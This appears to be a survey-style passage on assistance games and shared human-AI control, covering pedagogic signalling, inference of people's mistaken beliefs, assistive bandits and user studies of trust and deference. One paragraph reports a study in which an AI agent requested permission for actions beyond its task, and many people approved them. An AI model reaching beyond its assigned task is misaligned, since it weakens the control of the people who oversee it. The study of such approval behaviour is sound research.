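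The players come to share a code because the human rarely changes it and the agent adapts to each change. The human works out a good code for the needs so far and follows their half of it. The agent can use any learning algorithm that adjusts quickly enough. It sees the reward for each of its responses, so it can learn which response to give without learning what the human needed. The guarantee therefore concerns reward, and it applies only to humans who follow the prescribed algorithm.

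### One move that settles the goal

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identify a class of games that need no such period of adjustment, because the agent can learn everything it needs to know from a single human action. In their solution, the human is "pedagogic", choosing actions partly for what they convey, and the agent is "pragmatic", interpreting those actions as choices made for that purpose.

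In their example, the person and then the agent each add one block to a tower of two. The person wants either a wide shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. A correct block earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. Suppose the agent initially gives the wide shape a probability of 0.2.

An ordinary IRL agent assumes that the person acts as if alone. Somebody who wants the wide shape then always starts at the side. Somebody who wants the tall shape can start with either block, so they start at the side half the time. If the agent sees a block at the side, Bayes' rule gives

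$$P(\text{wide}\mid\text{side}) = \frac{0.2}{0.2 + 0.8\times 0.5} = \frac13 .$$

The agent still considers the tall shape more likely and puts a block on top. If the person puts a block on top, the agent concludes that they want the tall shape and completes it at the side. Nothing the person does will produce the wide shape, and the agent would make the same mistake with a perfectly rational person. The same happens whenever the agent's initial probability for the wide shape is below 1/3.

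Suppose the person foresees how this agent will respond and expects it to be a little unreliable, with $\beta = 1$. If they want the tall shape, starting on top earns 1.76 points on average and starting at the side earns 1.32, because the agent is more likely to act correctly after a clear signal. If they want the wide shape, starting at the side earns 0.68 points on average and starting on top loses 0.24. The person therefore starts on top for the tall shape and at the side for the wide one. A pragmatic agent that works through this reasoning knows the goal after one move, and the pair earns the full 2 points for either shape. The person's move gives the pragmatic agent all 0.72 bits of information about the goal, while the IRL agent gets 0.17 bits from the same two options.

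Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this single round of reasoning solves the whole game optimally if it assigns each goal a different action and the signals carry no penalty for the human. Finding the solution takes time proportional to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. The method uses a shortcut similar to Javdani and colleagues' hindsight optimization, which was only an approximation for their robot arm but is exact in this class of games.

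The class is narrow and excludes the paperclip game, because a human with $\theta = 0.49$ has to give up a little reward to send the right signal. The human also needs at least as many actions as there are goals, and no single action could distinguish $10^{400}$ houses. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac leave to future work the case where signals only partly separate the goals.

The person's reason to signal can also be very weak, because it depends on the imagined IRL agent sometimes making mistakes. If that agent is ten times as reliable, with $\beta = 10$, it will almost certainly build the tall shape whatever the person does. Somebody who wants the tall shape then gains only 0.0025 points by starting on top, compared with 0.44 before. A perfectly rational person would still act on this difference, but a real person might not notice it.

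### Agreeing on what the signals mean

This teaching works only if the agent interprets the human's actions as the human intended. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged the problem in 2016. Their reduction to a single planner assumes that somebody can program both players with a coordinated policy, which they call "clearly infeasible in reality". They left it to future work to explain how two independent players could arrive at such a policy.

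The more the players rely on an arbitrary code, the more they can communicate and the worse the outcome if they disagree about the code. In the AXRP interview, Hadfield-Menell imagined somebody in a maze who stops trying to solve it and uses left and right turns to spell out their reward function in binary, which lets them communicate as much as they like. But suppose every reward lies between 0 and 1 and the agent swaps the two digits. It then reads each reward $r$ as $1-r$ and pursues whatever the person likes least. Hadfield-Menell called this replacing a preference specification problem with a "preference specification specification problem". If the person instead solves the maze as well as they can, the agent learns less, but it relies only on people tending to do what they want, and their mistakes tend to be small.

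The same trade-off appears when people are still finding out what they like. In *The assistive multi-armed bandit*, Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019) study a person who pulls levers with unknown payoffs while an agent sees the pulls but not the payoffs. A person who does better alone doesn't necessarily do better with the agent's help, because it can be more useful to choose pulls that tell the agent what the payoffs were. For instance, the person could always pull the left lever after a win and the right one after a loss. *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) shows that purely communicative strategies can achieve the best possible learning performance, but can do arbitrarily badly if the agent decodes them wrongly.

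Laidlaw and colleagues answer the objection by fitting the model of the human to recordings of real people, which avoids the need for an agreed code. This approach worked in Minecraft, but it needs recordings and can't use signals that people haven't yet learned to send. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues instead let the players develop a code through experience, which takes many rounds and requires the human to keep to the code.

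Lazarski and Fernández Fisac derive the code from what the actions would mean if the human were working alone. They compare this to a Schelling point, a solution that people converge on without talking because it stands out, such as noon as a time to meet. A block at the side suits the wide shape at least as well as the tall one, so it is the natural signal for the wide one. Two players who both reason this way will arrive at the same code without agreeing on it first.

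A person who isn't trying to teach can still get the wrong shape. They might want the tall shape, start at the side because it makes no difference to them, and end up with the wide one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that the pragmatic agent at least responds to what the person does. The opening move determines which shape it builds, whatever it believed beforehand. An ordinary IRL agent that starts out fairly sure of the tall shape will build it after either move.

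## How people act once the agent shares control

To learn from someone who shares control with it, an agent has to make assumptions about whether the person is teaching, what they expect the agent to do, how readily they defer to it, and whether they already know what they want. If one of these assumptions is wrong, the agent can confidently draw the wrong conclusion about the person's values from their sensible behaviour.

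### Trusting the agent too much

In the corridor example, the agent breaks the vase half the time when it has control there, and the person knows this. Suppose instead that the person thinks the agent breaks it only one time in ten, and that the vase is worth 24 points to them. Taking the corridor saves the person 2 points, and the agent searches for the vase's value by raising its share of control $q$ each time they take it.

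| Agent share $q$ | Loss the person expects in the corridor | True expected loss | What the agent concludes when they take it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.48 | 2.4 | Vase worth less than 20 |
| 0.4 | 0.96 | 4.8 | Vase worth less than 10 |
| 0.8 | 1.92 | 9.6 | Vase worth less than 5 |

The person takes the corridor all three times because they trust the agent, and the agent infers that they hardly care about the vase. If the agent later drives alone, it will take the corridor on every trip, which saves the person 2 points but loses them 12 on average.

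The person may find out first, because the agent has a 57% chance of breaking the vase at least once on those three trips. If it does, the person would presumably trust it less and take the detour. But an agent that treats each choice as a hard constraint can't explain the detour, because it has already ruled out the possibility that the vase is worth more than 5 points.

### Inferring what somebody mistakenly believes

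An agent that may act next changes where each of the person's actions leads, so beliefs about the agent are a kind of belief about dynamics. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer beliefs about dynamics from behaviour, although they study people's beliefs about the physics of a game and not about a partner. They assume that people are noisily rational given their "internal dynamics", their own picture $T$ of what each action does. The method works like this:

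1. Record the person doing several tasks whose reward functions $R_i$ the program already knows.
2. For each task, look for action values $Q_i$ that make the recorded actions likely.
3. Require the values for every task to follow from that task's reward and one shared $T$:

$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T}\big[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\big], \qquad V_i(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_i(s,a).$$

4. Adjust $T$ and the values together until they fit the recordings and come close to satisfying this equation.

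Afterwards, the program can infer an unknown reward function by ordinary IRL, with $T$ in place of the real dynamics.

A single known task isn't enough to identify $T$. If the person is trying to reach a flag, a $T$ in which every action leads straight to the flag is consistent with anything they do. Using several tasks with different goals rules out a $T$ like this. Reddy and colleagues also tried restricting $T$ so that the person may confuse the effects of the available actions but can't expect an effect that none of those actions could have.

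In a simulated grid world, ordinary IRL failed to learn the rewards of a user with mistaken beliefs, while IRL with the learned $T$ recovered those rewards accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards at the same time did better than chance but much worse than learning $T$ first and then running IRL.

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, the spacecraft-landing game. They often crashed, as if they underestimated gravity. The method inferred that they played as though the game ran more slowly than it did. For each key press, the program worked out where the player expected the craft to go and chose the action that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale.

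The study with people is good evidence that the inferred beliefs were useful, but it didn't test reward inference, because the program only needed to estimate where the player wanted to be a moment later. The method also assumes that the person's beliefs stay fixed, which seems unlikely while they are getting used to a new partner.

### When beliefs and reward are both unknown

With 10 states and 4 actions, a noisily rational person's policy provides 30 independent numbers, too few to determine the 40 in the reward function. A full table of the person's beliefs about the dynamics adds 360 unknowns, since each of the 40 state-action pairs has nine free probabilities. By this count, determining the beliefs would take at least twelve tasks with known rewards. Reddy and colleagues avoided this in their continuous tasks by describing the beliefs with at most seven parameters.

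Rawat and Rust (2026) explain in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that economists usually assume "rational expectations", meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. The agent makes the same assumption about a chance handover when it takes for granted that the person knows its breakage rate. Rawat and Rust also describe a case where researchers could infer beliefs because they knew the reward. Professional tennis players presumably want to win the game, so where they serve shows how they think each serve affects their chances.

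The agent in the corridor could do something similar. The person's choice depends on the vase's value multiplied by the breakage rate they expect, so the agent can't separate the two by changing $q$. It could instead replace the vase with a bowl that it knows is worth 30 points to the person. Someone who expects one breakage in two will switch to the detour once $q$ passes 0.13, while someone who expects one in ten will switch only once it passes 0.67. The agent can then use the expected breakage rate it has measured to infer the vase's value, provided the person thinks it handles both objects equally carefully.

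This still assumes that the person acts sensibly given their beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a reward function plus a "planner", which turns rewards into behaviour. They show that if the planner can be irrational, every reward function is compatible with every policy. For example, someone who always protects the vase may value it and plan well, may want it broken but always choose the worst action by their own standards, or may want nothing and act from habit.

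Observing the person in more environments doesn't necessarily identify their reward, because the planner can be just as strange in those. Preferring simple explanations doesn't identify it either. Reversing the sign of the reward and having the planner reverse it back barely lengthens the description, and explaining behavior as habit can be simpler than the true explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the agent needs "normative assumptions", which it can't get from observation alone. Reddy and colleagues' method makes such an assumption by attributing people's systematic errors to their beliefs.

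### Literal people and people who teach

People who know that an agent is learning may choose actions to inform it, as in the equilibria of assistance games. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask what happens if the agent is wrong about whether a person is doing this. A "literal" human pursues the reward, while a "pedagogic" human chooses actions that would inform an agent expecting a literal human.

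In their example, people may walk on the pavement, and a robot has to infer only whether they may also walk on the grass. If they may, a literal human uses either half the time, while a pedagogic human always uses the grass to show that it is allowed. Suppose both answers are equally likely at first and the robot sees somebody on the pavement. A literal robot, which assumes the person is literal, lowers the probability that grass is allowed to 1/3, while a pedagogic robot, which assumes the person is teaching, lowers it to zero. The literal robot is only less sure than it could be if the person was teaching, but if the person wasn't, the pedagogic robot has become certain that grass is forbidden from a choice that may have been random.

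Milli and Dragan prove that treating a literal human as a teacher is never the better of the two mistakes. They rank the four possible pairings by the payoff that human and robot share, and each pairing does at least as well as the next:

1. a teacher with a robot that expects teaching
2. a teacher with a literal robot
3. a literal human with a literal robot
4. a literal human with a robot that expects teaching

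Each kind of human does best with the robot designed for their behaviour, because that robot is the best response to it. With a literal robot, a teacher is assumed to do at least as well as a literal human, since teaching is meant to improve on literal behaviour. Teaching therefore helps even a robot that isn't designed to learn from a teacher. The argument fails if people's attempts to teach make things worse.

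The test used recordings of sixty people crossing a grid to reach a goal worth 10 points. Each of three tile colours either was safe or subtracted 2 points per step, which gave eight possible reward functions. Some people earned points only for their own path. Others knew that another person would learn from their path and that they would receive that learner's points as a bonus.

As the theorem predicts, the robot did significantly worse when it assumed that literal people were teaching than when it assumed that teachers were acting literally. But even with people who were trying to teach, the literal robot did slightly better than the pedagogic one, although that difference could be chance. One reason may be that not all of these people taught, since the teaching model described only 70.0% of them better than the literal model did. In simulations with that mixture, the pedagogic robot's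 accuracy fell by about ten percentage points to 90%, which would still have beaten the literal robot, so real teachers must differ from the model in other ways too.

A model that predicts people's behaviour more accurately may still be worse at inferring their values, because predicting what people do is a different task from distinguishing their possible reasons for doing it. Milli and Dragan construct a case with nine observations in which one model gives the observed behaviour four times the probability that another does, but gives less probability to the correct rewards.

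### People who are still learning what they like

All of these people know what they want, but someone rearranging a desk may have to try several layouts to learn which one they prefer. The assistive bandit of Chan and colleagues models this situation. In each round, the person asks for an option, the robot carries out that option or a different one, and only the person sees the reward.

If the person already knows the best option and asks for it more often than any other, the robot can carry out the most frequent request, and the expected total regret stays finite however long this goes on. The same rule can fail badly with a person who is still learning which option is best. If the best option happens to do poorly on its first try, a person who always asks for whatever has looked best so far may never ask for it again, and the robot will keep choosing a worse one.

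The agent can still help if the person asks most often for the option with the best average so far. It tries every option occasionally, regardless of what the person requests, and does so less often over time. Otherwise, it carries out the person's most frequent request. The forced tries give the person experience they wouldn't have sought, and average regret goes to zero. When control passed to the agent at random, each step it took was a lost chance to observe a human choice. Here, the agent's steps can make the person's later choices more informative, because the person learns from them.

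Chan and colleagues also prove that the robot can keep its probability of choosing wrongly among $N$ options to at most $f$ only if the person's requests carry at least $(1-f)\log_2 N - 1$ bits about which option is best. With 16 options and a 10% error rate, that is 2.6 bits. A person who learns well can therefore still be hard to help if their requests don't reveal what they have learned.

A person who learns poorly alone can still be an excellent partner if their requests reveal their rewards. For example, if every reward is 0 or 1, a person might ask for the same option again after a 1 and a different one after a 0. Alone, they would never settle on the best option, so their regret would grow in proportion to time. But the robot can infer the last reward exactly from each request, so it can use the best known strategy as if it had seen the rewards itself. In simulations with four options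 and 50 rounds, this pair had a regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best learner acting alone.

The table shows how much reward the robot's help added for five simulated learners.

| How the person chooses | Robot knows how they learn | Robot assumes they already know what they like |
|---|---|---|
| Usually the best average so far | +2.13 | −3.95 |
| Same again after a 1, switch after a 0 | +3.75 | −1.97 |
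| Each option as often as it seems likely to be best | +0.60 | −0.19 |
| Favours options that might turn out well, with some noise | +2.43 | +1.28 |
| Near-optimal learning | −0.71 | −1.50 |

The loss in the first column of the last row comes from imperfect training, since the robot could have avoided it by carrying out every request. Assuming that a learner already knew what they liked made the robot's help harmful in four out of five cases.

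Chan and colleagues also tried a version closer to switched control, where the robot either acts or lets the person act. The robot tended to try all the options, then watch what the person chose, then act on what it had seen. A strategy that only communicates is less useful in this version, because every choice the person makes takes effect.

None of these results requires the robot to learn the whole reward function. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask what an observer who never intervenes can learn about it in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*. If the only assumption is that the learner's average regret goes to zero, the observer can do almost as well as the learner by copying the last action, but can't in general recover the rewards. For example, when somebody settles on thrillers, the observer can tell that they like thrillers best but not how much they like comedies.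 If the learner is noisily rational and its estimates converge to the truth, the observer can recover the rewards of the different actions, provided the learner's reliability is known and the rewards have a fixed total.

### Deference and adaptation in user studies

Sharing control can change people's choices even when the odds and payoffs stay the same. Chen and Zhang (2025), in *The Impact of Automation on Risk-Taking*, had 55 students inflate simulated balloons for a small payment per pump, which they lost if the balloon burst. Each balloon was equally likely to burst at any pump from the 2nd to the 45th, so stopping after 22 or 23 pumps earned the most on average. On balloons that didn't burst, people stopped after 17.0 pumps when they pumped themselves and after 14.8 when a computer pumped until they told it to stop.

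In a further experiment, people felt less in control with more automation, and this feeling statistically accounted for the drop in risk-taking. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025) found the same loss of felt control among 24 people who used a dial to set how much a robot arm helped them. An agent that assumes choices depend only on outcomes would mistake the drop in risk-taking for a stronger dislike of losses, so in the corridor it might overestimate how much the person values the vase.

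Deference has the opposite effect, because people allow things they might not want. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), an AI agent asked permission for actions beyond its task. People in the ordinary approval condition allowed 40.3% of these actions. People who had first written their own permission policy allowed 66.8%, perhaps because they relied on the policy to catch problems. Suppose half of the requested actions are unwanted, and people approve 95% of the wanted ones (an invented figure) and the unwanted ones at the rates in the study. An approval then lowers the probability that an action is unwanted from 0.50 to 0.30 in the ordinary condition, but only to 0.41 after people write a policy.

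How much control people give an agent may depend more on the person than on the task. Software developers in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) rated how independently they let coding agents work. The share who allowed high independence ranged from 34% for planning to 53% for testing, but ratings varied much more between developers than between activities. An agent that learned from one group of users how much people defer could therefore be badly wrong about the next user.

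A person's behavior also changes with experience. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, an Anthropic study of its coding agent found that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often. If they are watching for trouble instead of checking each step, their silence means something different from a beginner's.

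People's physical commands also change as they adapt. *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026) reports that people steering two robot arms may tense opposing muscles until they get used to shifts in control. In *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), some people wandered in place while trying to make sense of a robot that didn't always follow their commands. A robot that treated this tensing or wandering as evidence about its user's goals would be misinterpreting the user's confusion.

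The form of sharing also affects how people act. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) put 24 drivers in a simulator where the automation sometimes steered towards a motorcyclist without warning. When driver and automation turned the wheel together, drivers reacted sooner, intervened more often and used less peak force than when pushing the wheel switched the automation off. The researchers had to define reactions and interventions differently for the two systems, which may explain part of these differences. Still, a model of intervention timing fitted to one system probably wouldn't work well for the other.

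### What the remedies cost

An agent can keep several models of the person's beliefs and update them along with its estimate of the reward. Suppose the agent in the corridor thinks the person is equally likely to expect the vase to break half the time or a tenth of the time. At $q = 0.2$, the person's choice gives 0.31 bits about how much they value the vase, down from 1 bit when the agent knows what they expect. Observing more choices at the fork can't fully make up for this, because someone who cares little about the vase may keep making the same choices as someone who values it but expects it to break rarely.

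*Adaptive Shared Control with Online Bounded-Rational Human Behavior Estimation* (Ascencio Trejo, Pieters and Alcan, 2026) describes a robot that estimates which model of human reasoning fits a person while the two control a device together. In the simplest model, the person ignores the robot. In the next, the person responds to a robot built for the first kind of person, and so on. The robot compares the device's movement with each model's predictions and gives old evidence less weight in case the person changes. It then responds to the whole range of plausible models, which worked better in simulations than relying on the most likely one. But the robot already knows the shared goal, so it only has to infer how the person reasons, and it can't recognise a way of reasoning that its models don't include.

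A cautious agent can instead draw only conclusions that hold under every plausible model. If the person may expect any breakage rate from one in ten to one in two, taking the detour at $q = 0.2$ still shows that the vase is worth more than 20 points, but taking the corridor shows nothing. Reading people literally is a milder form of this caution, and it loses some of the information a skilled teacher could convey. In the bandit simulations, a robot trained for people who usually choose the arm with the best average so far helped all four imperfect learners, though it helped the three it wasn't trained for less than the best model for each would have.

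The agent can also get a baseline by stepping back for a while and letting the person act alone, so that their expectations about the agent no longer matter. If somebody always takes the corridor when acting alone but avoids it when the agent may take over, the agent is the reason. But the baseline doesn't show whether they avoid it because of a precious vase or because they have little faith in the agent. They also have to do without help while the agent collects the baseline. In *Teleoperator-Aware and CBF-Based Adaptive Nonlinear MPC for Shared Autonomy in Obstacle Avoidance* (2025), help with steering a legged robot halved people's effort without significantly changing how long the task took. Going without such help could be exhausting for somebody who controls a robot arm with a headrest, and the agent would have to ask them to do so again whenever their trust in it had changed.
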